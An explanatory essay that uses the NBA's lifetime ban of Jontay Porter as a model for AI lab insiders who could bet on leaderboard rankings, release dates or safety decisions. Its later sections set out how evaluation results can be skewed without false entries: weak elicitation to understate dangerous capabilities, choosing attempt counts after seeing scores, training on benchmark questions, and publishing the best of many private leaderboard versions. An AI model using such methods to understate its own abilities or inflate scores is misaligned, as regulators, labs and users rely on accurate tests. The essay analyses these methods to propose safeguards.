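# Sports betting bans and lifetime exclusion as a model for AI lab insiders and safety evaluations

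## The sports rules and the problem at AI labs

Professional sports leagues forbid their players, coaches, referees and staff from betting on the sport, and they can exclude offenders for life. In April 2024 the National Basketball Association (NBA) banned Jontay Porter, a reserve player for the Toronto Raptors, for life. Leagues have these rules because insiders know things that the betting public does not, and some can change how a game goes. Staff at AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, are now in a similar position. They can bet on model rankings, release dates and safety decisions, and some can influence the test results that affect all three.

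### The Porter case

The NBA found that Porter had committed three offences, according to a league statement quoted by NBC Sports: passing confidential information to bettors, betting on NBA games, and "limiting his own participation in one or more games for betting purposes".

The third offence set off the investigation. Michigan Public's *NBA bans Jontay Porter after gambling probe shows he shared information* (2024), an Associated Press report, gives the figures. Before a game against the Sacramento Kings on 20 March 2024, Porter told a bettor about his health. Another bettor then put $80,000 on a parlay, a combined bet that pays only if every part of it wins. Each part was a bet that one of Porter's statistics would stay below a set number. The U.S. Department of Justice calls these "under prop" bets. A prop, or proposition bet, is a bet on an event within a game rather than its outcome.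 Porter left the court after 2 minutes and 43 seconds, saying he was ill. He had no points and two rebounds, and the betting lines were about 7.5 points and 5.5 rebounds. The parlay would have won $1.1 million, but the betting company froze it and paid nothing.

Porter had made a similar early exit on 26 January. He played 4 minutes and 24 seconds against the Los Angeles Clippers and finished with no points, three rebounds and one assist, below bookmakers' lines of 5.5, 4.5 and 1.5.

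Porter also bet on NBA games himself, using another person's account. The league found at least 13 such bets, ranging from $15 to $22,000. He bet $54,094 in total and received $76,059, for a profit of $21,965. He didn't play in any of the games. Three of the bets were multi-game parlays, including one that bet on the Raptors to lose, and all three lost. His associates would have made roughly fifty times his profit from a single bet on something he could control.

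Porter pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy in a Brooklyn federal court in July 2024. CBS Sports' *Ex-NBA player Jontay Porter pleads guilty for wire fraud after betting scandal* put his likely fines and restitution at $456,000 and reported that the scheme netted his co-conspirators $1 million. The second figure is probably too high, because ABC News' *Man pleads guilty in betting scheme that ensnared ex-NBA player Jontay Porter* reports that the bettors were on course to win more than $1 million until a betting company blocked much of it. Porter told the court that he took part because of gambling debts.

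The first defendant sentenced was a bettor, Timothy McCormack, who received two years in prison (The Pulse of NH, *1st defendant sentenced in NBA gambling scheme gets 2 years in prison*, 2026). Porter was still awaiting sentencing in December 2026 (KTRH, *Banned NBA Player Jontay Porter Reveals Gambling Struggles*, 2026), and CBS News' *8 takeaways from Jontay Porter* (2026) describes prison as a possibility. That same month, a co-defendant in a related case against another former player, Terry Rozier, pleaded guilty (iGaming Times, *Deniro Laster Pleads Guilty in Rozier NBA Betting Case*, 2026). Porter has returned to professional basketball in a small independent league, which the NBA's ban does not cover.

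### Four steps

The regime that caught Porter has four steps: bar insiders from betting, punish manipulation whatever the motive, watch the betting markets, and exclude offenders.

The first step is a betting ban, a rule that forbids a defined group from betting on defined events. Michigan Public reported that the NBA has strict betting rules for players and employees. The players' rule is in the league's agreement with their union. It covers any player who bets money or anything else of value on a game in the NBA or its development league, directly or through someone else. The rule applies whether or not the player has inside information. When Porter bet on games he was not playing in, the league had to prove only that he was a player and had bet, which is much easier than proving what he knew.

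Manipulation is a separate offence, whether or not the offender placed a bet. Match fixing means improperly arranging the result or course of a contest, usually for gain. Spot-fixing, which is closer to what Porter did, means arranging one small event within the contest without necessarily changing who wins. The gain can take many forms. In an indictment announced in 2026 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Former National Basketball Association Players, Current Player Agent, and Three Other Individuals*), prosecutors allege that Malik Beasley, then of the Milwaukee Bucks, told a former teammate before certain games how he would depart from his usual numbers. For one game, the alleged plan was fewer points and more rebounds than usual. His alleged reward was mostly relief from gambling debts. These charges are unproven.

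Players may also lose on purpose when no money is involved. At the 2012 London Olympics, the Badminton World Federation disqualified four women's doubles pairs who had tried to lose group matches to get an easier opponent in the next round.

Rules like these would do little if nobody noticed the offences, and in Porter's case the betting industry noticed first. Licensed betting operators and an organisation that monitors legal betting markets told the NBA about unusual bets on his performance. A very large bet on the statistics of a player who averaged 4.4 points a game stands out. The league's commissioner, Adam Silver, had argued in a 2014 article that betting should be legal so that someone could monitor it. Sports Illustrated's *Inside the ‘Double Life’ of Jontay Porter* (2026) recalls that he wanted to bring gambling "out of the underground and into the sunlight". The Porter case only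 partly supports his argument. Legal bookmakers exposed the suspicious bet, but a legal bookmaker had also offered it, and Silver said in 2024 that the case raised questions about which bets the industry offers.

The last step is lifetime exclusion, a permanent ban from any role in the sport that the rules cover. It removes the player from the position that made the offence possible. Under the players' agreement, the player cannot appeal the commissioner's decision on a betting charge. Rogelberg reported in *The NBA just issued its first gambling ban in 70 years* (2024) that Porter was the first NBA player in 70 years to be banned for life for gambling.

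### What AI labs test, and who relies on it

Sports integrity rules and AI model testing developed separately, so a comparison has to draw on both fields. Three kinds of AI results are relevant.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. A programming benchmark, for example, might measure how many of the same few hundred bugs in real software each model can fix. Universities, companies and non-profits build benchmarks, and labs often run them on their own models and publish the scores.

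A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. Some leaderboards sort models by benchmark score. Others, such as Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), rank them by the votes of users, who put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better answer.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. Testers may measure how much a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or how easily a user can get past its refusals. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability. A model that fails a hacking task on a single attempt may succeed with better instructions, suitable software tools and ten attempts. A tester who doesn't try hard can therefore report a low score without falsifying anything.

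Labs carry out many of these evaluations themselves before they release a model. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and outside organisations such as METR, a non-profit evaluator, also test some models by agreement with the labs. The term "insider" therefore has to cover anyone whose work gives them early knowledge of an evaluation result or influence over it, including contractors and outside testers.

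Labs use the results of safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would really help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Regulators also rely on evaluations. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks and to keep documentation that the EU's AI Office can demand. Investors and corporate customers look at benchmark scores and leaderboards when they choose between labs, though it is hard to say how much weight they give them.

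### Betting on a test result

A prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, is an exchange where people trade event contracts. An event contract typically pays one dollar if a future event happens and nothing if it does not. The settlement source is the website, report or person whose statement decides the payout.

Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a certain lab's model stands first on a certain leaderboard at the end of the month, and suppose it costs 30 cents. A buyer gains 70 cents if the model comes first and loses 30 cents if it does not. For someone who puts the chance at *p*, the expected profit on each contract, leaving out fees, is

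*p* × $1.00 − $0.30.

Buying is worthwhile only if *p* is above 30 percent, so people read the price as a rough estimate of probability. For an employee who has seen unpublished scores and is sure that the model will come first, *p* is 100 percent. She can buy 10,000 contracts for $3,000 and collect $10,000. If she is sure that the model will not come first, she can buy the opposite contract for about 70 cents and make about 30 cents on each.

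An employee can also profit from influencing the outcome. One who has no information beyond what the market price reflects, but who can raise the chance from 30 to 60 percent, makes an average of 30 cents on every contract. The same arithmetic applies to Porter's parlay, where a stake of $80,000 for a payout of $1.1 million corresponds to a contract at about 7 cents. He was able to make the unlikely event close to certain by walking off the court.

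The first kind of case has already come up at a technology company. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reported that prosecutors have charged a Google employee with making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people searched for.

### Trading on a result and altering it

Porter's three offences involve two kinds of wrongdoing. Betting and tipping off bettors are both forms of trading on a result, in which someone in a privileged position makes money from an event or helps others do so. Cutting short his own games was altering a result. The two went together in his case, but either can occur alone.

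| | Nobody alters the result | Somebody alters the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody trades on it** | Sport: Damon Jones, a former NBA player and coach, and the sale of inside information. AI: an employee who has seen the scores buys contracts on the ranking. | Sport: Porter's game of 20 March 2024. AI: a tester bets on a low score, then makes little effort at elicitation. |
| **Nobody trades on it** | An honest contest or an honest test. | Sport: the badminton pairs of 2012. AI: a team weakens a safety evaluation so that a model can ship on time. |

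The U.S. Department of Justice describes Jones's offence as part of a scheme to profit from inside information from several NBA teams, players and coaches. He pleaded guilty to that offence and to taking part in rigged poker games. Betting on inside information cheats whoever takes the other side and may breach a duty to an employer, but the information is valuable because it is true. Likewise, a lab employee can bet on a correct safety score without making it less accurate.

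Altering a result does a different kind of harm, and to different people. If a tester understates a model's ability to help with a weapon, the lab may release the model with weak safeguards, and the regulator may read an inaccurate report. This harms everyone who relied on the result, including the great majority who have never placed a bet.

Betting and altering results encourage each other. A person who holds 10,000 contracts on a score has $10,000 at stake and a reason to change the score, so a betting ban removes one motive for altering results. It leaves other motives, such as a launch date, a bonus, shares in the company, or reluctance to bring bad news, which are probably stronger at an AI lab. Market monitoring has the same limit, because it can detect an altered result only if somebody bets on it. Badminton officials in 2012 could see the players serving into the net in front of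 a full arena, so they didn't need an alert from a bookmaker. But safety evaluations mostly take place in private, and a market monitor would find no trace of a tester who weakened one without placing a bet.

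## Bets that AI staff can place, and the cases so far

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, list contracts on much of what AI labs do in public. Kalshi operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal regulator of event contracts. Polymarket's main platform is closed to people in the United States. Polymarket records trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that lets anyone follow an account but doesn't show who owns it. Most of the AI contracts concern leaderboard rankings, scores and release dates, and a few concern safety.

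### Who leads the leaderboard

Some of the heaviest trading is on which model or company will lead Arena's text leaderboard on a set date. The leaderboard ranks models by users' votes, and both exchanges use the version with "style control" off, which omits Arena's statistical correction for the length and formatting of answers. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives the rules for the contracts that end on 31 December 2026.

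| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| **Each contract names** | One model | One company |
| **Time of the check** | 10 a.m. Eastern time | Noon Eastern time |
| **Deciding column** | "Rank (UB)" | "Rank" |
| **Tiebreakers, in order** | Higher Arena score, more votes, earlier release | Higher Arena score (unrounded), alphabetical order of companies |

If Arena's site is down at noon, Polymarket waits and uses the first ranking that appears afterwards.

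A Google employee who expects an unreleased model to take first place can buy Polymarket's Google contract, which pays out if any Google model wins. On Kalshi, the new model may not be listed, but she can still profit by betting against every model that is. In July, September and October 2026, none of Kalshi's listed models finished first, so every bet against them paid out.

Trading on Polymarket's monthly contract peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026. DeFi Rate's monthly figures from August 2025 to October 2026 add up to about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. The totals include every trade, so the same money can be counted several times. The Kalshi figure also values each contract at one dollar, even if the buyer paid only a few cents.

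Polymarket also offers much smaller contracts on which model leads on a single day. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* shows $67,000 of trading on the contract for 17 April 2026, including $40,000 on one Claude model. The model with the highest number in Arena's "Score" column at noon won that contract. The contract for 20 June used the "Rank" column instead and drew $8,000 from 105 traders, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?*. Polymarket doesn't add models to these contracts after they open, and any newcomer counts as "Other". If two models tie on both rank and score, alphabetical order decides the winner.

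Contracts with a longer horizon are not always bigger. A contract on which company would have the top score at the end of 2025 drew $182,000 from 429 traders, according to Polymarket Explorer. Under the contract's rules, a tie for first place was enough to win.

### Scores and release dates

A score contract is a bet on whether a model will reach a certain score. In June 2026 Polymarket had one on whether the next model in Anthropic's Claude Mythos line would enter the Arena leaderboard at 1530 or higher, and another with the threshold at 1540. Polymarket Explorer lists $77,500 of trading on the first and $62,900 on the second. Prices pointed to a score between 1530 and 1540, perhaps only because Arena had already published it.

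These contracts resemble the bets on Porter's points and rebounds. A few points either way can be enough to win one, so nobody has to change which model is best. Arena's staff, who see the votes come in, are as much insiders here as the lab's employees.

A release contract pays if a company launches a product by a certain date. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week in mid-December 2025. Kalshi and Polymarket also had contracts on whether OpenAI would announce in 2026 that it had developed artificial general intelligence, an AI system as smart as a person. Traders put the chance at 11 to 15 percent.

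Leaderboard contracts depend partly on votes from the public, but the company alone decides when to launch a model or make an announcement. Many people at a lab, including engineers, marketing staff and outside contractors, know a launch date in advance, and a smaller number can change it. If a contract's deadline is midnight on Saturday, a manager who postpones a launch from Friday to Monday changes who gets paid, even if there is a good engineering reason for the delay.

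### Safety contracts

Kalshi has a contract that pays if xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 1 January 2027. The rules are in *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a listing in the cryptocurrency wallet app Solflare. The settlement source is The New York Times. In June 2026 the contract cost about 13 cents.

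The rules set no minimum length or size for a pause. If a lab halted one training run for a few days and gave safety as the reason, the contract might pay if the newspaper reported it. A safety researcher whose test results could prompt such a halt would have some influence over the outcome, and so would anyone who could tell a reporter about it.

Kalshi bars all employees of the settlement source from trading this contract, as well as anybody who holds "material, non-public information" on the subject, meaning secret facts important enough to affect the price. A restaurant critic at The New York Times therefore may not buy the contract, whatever he knows, but an engineer at Anthropic may if she has no such information. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* quotes the second rule in the same words from a contract on Tesla's quarterly production,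 so the rule is not specific to AI.

Kalshi's outright ban covers the people who report the outcome, which is close to the reverse of the NBA's ban on every player, regardless of what he knows. To act against an engineer at one of the four labs, the exchange would have to show what she knew when she traded, and that could be hard at a lab with thousands of staff.

The questions that come closest to the result of a safety evaluation involve no real money. Anthropic classifies its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), and it adopted the stricter ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Metaculus, a forecasting site where users don't stake money, has a question on when the company will reach ASL-4. Mantic's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* shows a copy of the question on Manifold, a market that uses play money called mana. Trading on the copy totaled 884 mana, or about $9 at the rate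 Manifold used in 2023. With so little trading, the prices contradicted each other, giving ASL-4 a 50 percent chance by one deadline in 2028 and a 48 percent chance by a later one.

Manifold settles the question "as reported by Anthropic", and the company's report would rest on its own tests. The thresholds that the question cites include whether a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic and whether it can substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The people who run those tests would learn the answer first, and how they elicit the model's abilities would help to determine it. If Kalshi listed this question on the terms of its pause contract, Anthropic would be the settlement source and the employment ban would cover all its staff. The existing pause contract places no such ban on them, though some are just as close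 to the decision.

### The Manifold leak of 2023

The earliest case involved play money. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. CAIS published it on 30 May. Ten days earlier, someone who knew of the plan had opened three questions on Manifold about whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

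Traders with no inside knowledge quickly pushed the May question down from 50 to 10 percent, and people who knew about the statement bought it back up. One of them said afterwards that he had seen the text, the signatories and the release date early, and had told two others. A few insiders agreed not to buy above 55 percent so they could keep buying at a low price without revealing that they had inside information. One of the site's best forecasters was 95 percent sure that somebody was trading on inside information, but he lost mana on the May question because he misjudged the timing.

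CAIS asked the questions' creator to delete them, since an early leak could have spoiled its preparations for the press. Manifold had no policy of deleting questions for that reason. The creator sold his shares and tried to make the market less visible, which drew more attention to it. One signatory, who knew roughly when the statement would appear, stayed up until she saw it online and only then bought shares, raising the price from 59 to 92 percent.

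Nobody altered the statement or its date, so the insiders only traded on a result. They stood to gain very little money, which suggests that a ban limited to real-money exchanges would miss some leaks. The loss to CAIS would have been the same if they had bet dollars, because outsiders could infer from the price that something was coming.

### Bets before OpenAI's launches

Suspicious real-money bets followed. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a Wired report at length, describes one from November 2023. Two days after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, a new Polymarket account bet that he would return. The account made more than $16,000 and never bet again.

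In the largest cluster, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025. In December, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made a combined profit of over $13,000, according to The Information.

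Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. It based this on factors including the age of the account, its trading history and the size of the bet.

It is hard to say how many of the 77 were insider trades. People also use new accounts to place large bets on rumours, and the published figures leave out how many similar accounts bet on the wrong date and lost. If another 13 new accounts had put $300,000 on a later browser launch, the winning cluster would look much less remarkable. The 13 accounts may also belong to one person, and an account holder with inside information might be a supplier, a journalist or an employee's friend rather than an employee. This kind of search would probably miss an employee who placed small bets from an old account, so the true number could be higher or lower than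 77.

Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, told Wired that the browser cluster "raises a real question about whether the secret is getting out". The evidence supports that, but a count of unidentified accounts is not enough to establish his other claim, that the data showed insider trading "happening all over the place".

### The dismissal at OpenAI

OpenAI has confirmed one case. Early in 2026 Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff in an internal message that the company had dismissed an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". Wired called it the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over prediction-market trades. According to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), OpenAI had recently updated its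 policy to ban such bets explicitly.

OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so its staff learned only that somebody had lost a job. Outsiders don't know which event the bets concerned, how much the employee won, or whether any of the 60 flagged accounts was involved. They also don't know whether the employee could influence the outcome or only had inside information about it. When the NBA banned Porter, it published the number of his bets, the amounts and the games. This showed other players what the league would punish and let reporters check its account against other evidence.

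The exchanges had not always discouraged this kind of trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket chief executive Shayne Coplan said in 2025 that his market "creates this financial incentive to divulge information". By the time the dismissal became public, Kalshi had begun announcing bans for insider trading, including one on a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast.

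### The Spagnuolo case

The best-documented case involves an employee of Google, which develops AI models, but the bets in the charges were about search rankings. In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer who had worked at Google since 2014 and lived in Switzerland. *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, describes it as the first prediction-market insider trading charge against an employee of a public company. A month earlier the government had charged a special forces soldier who made over $400,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

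Every December, Google publishes "Year in Search", a list of the year's most prominent searches. Polymarket had contracts on who would be the most searched person of 2025 and who would make the top five, and it used Google's list to settle them. According to InGame, the criminal complaint alleges that Spagnuolo opened the confidential data on 15 October 2025 and that his account, AlphaRaccoon, placed its first bets on the list the next day. The internal tool he used displayed a red "Google Confidential" banner.

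His information was good but could still change. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to come top. When the internal data later showed the singer D4vd in the lead, he allegedly placed new bets. Google said the tool was available to all its employees. If so, a ban limited to the team that compiled the list would not have covered him.

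He staked $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December and made a profit of about $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Prosecutors charged him with violating the Commodity Exchange Act, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry up to 20 years each. The CFTC brought a civil suit at the same time. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Sues Google Employee Over Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket* notes that he could face fines and a permanent ban from trading on the exchanges the agency regulates. A ban would not stop him from working at a technology company.

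Spagnuolo is contesting these allegations, and on 2 September 2026 his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), again quoting Wired, reports that he does not outright deny making money from Google's internal information. His lawyers argue that the contracts were ordinary bets outside the Commodity Exchange Act, that US law does not apply to a foreigner using a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. The motion is the latest reported step in the case.

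The AlphaRaccoon account may also have bet on the launch of an AI model. Before the arrest, Haeju Jeong, an engineer at Meta, wrote on Twitter that the account had made more than $150,000 by predicting the early release of Google's Gemini 3.0, according to Card Player. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention Gemini. Even if Jeong was right, the win alone would not prove that the account's owner had inside information about the launch.

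In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI employee in a case unrelated to betting, after the company found a recording device in an executive meeting room (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI worker terminated after recording device found at company*).

### No proven bet on a safety evaluation

Nobody has publicly shown that anyone bet on the result of a safety evaluation or altered one to win a bet. The known cases involve an open letter, product launches, a chief executive's job and a list of popular searches. In each case, the proven or suspected wrongdoing is trading on a result. There is no evidence that anyone changed a result, but OpenAI has said too little about the employee it dismissed to rule that out in its case.

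This is only weak evidence that safety evaluations are free of the problem. Labs can handle such cases privately, and OpenAI's case became public only because a journalist learned of an internal message. There has also been little to bet on. The pause contract depends on a company's decision, which may not follow from a test, and the ASL-4 questions pay nothing of value.

The sums in the Spagnuolo case indicate which AI contracts are big enough to attract a similar bettor. Prosecutors say he spread $2.75 million over roughly 25 contracts, an average of about $110,000 each. That average exceeds the entire volume of the leaderboard contract for 17 April 2026 and of either Claude Mythos score contract. His total stake exceeds Kalshi's monthly volume on the top AI model in every month from August 2025 to October 2026 except February. It equals about 65 percent of the volume on Polymarket's monthly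 leaderboard contract in October 2026, but 8 percent in December 2025.

A bettor's winnings come from the people on the other side, so nobody could make $1.2 million on a contract with $67,000 of trading. Polymarket's monthly leaderboard contract and its most popular release contracts could support bets on something like Spagnuolo's scale, at least in busy months. The single-day and score contracts could yield perhaps a few thousand or tens of thousands of dollars. That is little compared with a senior AI researcher's pay, but it might matter more to a contractor, and Porter risked his NBA career for winnings of that size.

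## How an evaluation result can be altered, and what would reveal it

The result of an AI evaluation depends on many choices that readers never see. Lab staff or outside testers pick the tests, choose a version of the model, run it and grade its answers. Anyone who wants a different result can interfere at one of these points, often without recording anything false. Several disputes over such choices have become public since 2024. None is known to have involved a bet, and in most, nobody has shown that a published number was false.

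### From the choice of tests to the write-up

The table follows a result from start to finish.

| Step | Who has influence | An improper change | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | The lab's safety team, its managers, outside testers | Dropping a test after a bad early result | A plan registered in advance |
| Access to questions | The benchmark's makers and funders, the lab's training staff | Training the model on the questions or answers | Sealed questions that no lab has seen |
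| Choice of model version | The lab | Testing a version that differs from the released one, or reporting only the best of many | Disclosure of every version tested, and a test of the released one |
| Elicitation | Whoever runs the test, and the lab that supplies access and tools | Making little effort to bring out a dangerous ability | A second team's rerun |
| Number of attempts | Whoever runs the test | Choosing the number after seeing the results | The registered plan and complete logs |
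| Grading | Expert graders, voting users, the people who set up an automatic grader | Marking leniently, or voting for one's own employer | A second team's regrading of the saved answers |
| Threshold | The lab's leadership | Moving the line once the score is known | A threshold fixed in the registered plan |
| Write-up | The report's authors, the lab's lawyers and press staff | Leaving out the runs that went badly | Complete logs, and a separate report by the outside tester |

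A registered plan is a dated document that the testers file with an outsider before they see any scores. If the plan lists six tests and the report covers four, a reader can ask what happened to the other two. Complete logs record every run, including those the testers abandoned, so an auditor can see whether the reported runs were typical.

The number of attempts shows why a plan has to be specific. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

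1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

A lab could truthfully publish either figure. If its threshold for stricter safeguards is 50 percent, it would add them under one figure and release the model without them under the other, so someone who picks the figure after seeing both is also choosing whether the safeguards are added.

Plans and logs are much less effective against weak elicitation. A tester who leaves out a useful software tool, or allows ten minutes for a task that needs an hour, will produce complete and accurate logs of a poor test. The best check is a second team that tries harder. If the second team gets 60 percent where the original testers got 20, the original result was almost certainly too low, because a model is very unlikely to succeed that often at something it cannot do. The rerun doesn't reveal whether the original testers were careless, short of time or told not to try hard. If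 the second team also gets 20 percent, both results may still be too low.

A rerun also depends on what the lab provides, because it may need a version of the model that only the lab can supply. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help with biological weapons, asks labs for versions without safety filters or safety training, because refusals could hide a model's capabilities.

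Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement, even when the threshold stays the same. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's conclusion does not imply bad faith. However, when one company writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed it, outsiders would struggle to tell a self-serving reading from an honest one.

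### FrontierMath and access to the questions

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, far more than any earlier model. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to both the problems and the solutions. Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before it announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for them.

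Epoch first defended itself in a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, saying it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material for training. No outsider can check a verbal agreement. Epoch also mentioned a holdout set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, but later said the set was still unfinished. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he wrote that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

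There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The problem was that it could have, and that readers of the score didn't know this.

The planned holdout set had 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The check is simple: a model that has learned the available solutions should do noticeably worse on problems whose solutions it has never seen. With only 50 problems, though, the check is rough. For a model that solves half of them on average, chance alone moves the score with a standard deviation of

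√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7 percentage points.

The score on the other 250 problems varies by about 3 points. Even if both groups of problems were equally hard, the gap between the two scores would therefore have to be about 15 points before chance was an unlikely explanation. A lab that gained 5 points from having the solutions would probably go undetected. Withholding the solutions also gives only partial protection, since anyone who has the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them.

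But Epoch could run the models itself. When it tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. The earlier figure could still have been accurate, because OpenAI had used a different version of o3 and probably more computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had changed. Three of the steps in the table could each explain part of the gap, and an outsider couldn't tell how much each one contributed.

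Epoch has promised to disclose sponsors and their access to data from the outset, to the public and to the problem writers. It is allowed to test any model on the commissioned problems and publish the results. But under the agreement it described, OpenAI owned all 300 problems, including the holdout set, and Epoch could not share them without OpenAI's written permission. Another team that wanted to check OpenAI's score by repeating the test would therefore need OpenAI's consent.

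SecureBio has stricter rules for its own tests. It shares its holdout questions with nobody outside the organisation and regularly compares scores on them with scores on its other questions. It also inserts canary strings, unusual character sequences that make leaked questions easier to detect. Labs receive only summary scores, so they cannot work out which questions to train for.

### The best of 27 versions

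A lab can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard used to settle many prediction-market contracts on AI. The study combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

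"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, reports that the leaderboard's operator let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model at once under false names. Each company saw all the scores for its versions and didn't have to publish any of them. From January to March 2025, shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard. Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. No academic lab tested a private version in those months.

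Publishing the best of many scores exploits random error. Suppose a lab has 27 versions of equal quality, each with a true score of 1,500, and the measured scores carry a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of *N* measured scores will on average be

1,500 + *c*(*N*) × 10,

where *c*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. Its value is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. So a lab that publishes the best of 27 gains about 20 points on average. Every vote is real, every score follows correctly from the votes, and the lab makes no false entry anywhere.

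On Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means users would prefer the higher-rated model in about 53 percent of direct comparisons. Even this very small advantage can change the order when several models are close together. Twenty points is also twice the gap between the thresholds of Polymarket's two Claude Mythos contracts.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling the operator. One entry scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation close to the 10 points in the example, so a gap of 17 between identical models is unremarkable. A lab that submitted the model twice and kept the better score would have gained four places without improving the model.

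They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The advantage is harder to judge in this case because some of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A lab that tests several candidates and releases the one users like best is doing ordinary product development. The score becomes misleading when the lab hides how many candidates it tried, because readers then can't allow for luck.

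The study is less clear about the size of the effect. Its summary of a simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 private versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticise, but they disclose this, and the test with identical models is easy to repeat. The basic argument doesn't depend on the simulated figures, because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average.

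Private testing also gives a company more of Arena's questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than 30 percent combined. In their experiments, increasing the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70 percent raised a model's win rate on a test resembling Arena from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but improved it little on other tasks. A company that trains on this data may break no rule, but its score will overstate how much its model has improved.

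Singh and colleagues called for a ban on withdrawing scores, a public limit on how many private versions can be tested at once (three, for instance), and fairer rules for how often each model appears and when the operator removes it. The operator, then called LMArena, adopted only part of this in its policy of 27 May 2025. It promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025 and to keep a public list of retired models. If a company has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena labels the released model's score "provisional" until users have cast 2,000 new votes.

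New votes are a good remedy, because luck in the private test does not carry over to them. But the limit is high enough that a lab testing exactly 10 equally strong versions gains about 15 points on average and gets no label. The policy still allows every company to test several versions privately, and LMArena sends those scores only to the company. It may release the votes later, but without the models' names, so an outsider cannot count how many versions a company tested to get a published score.

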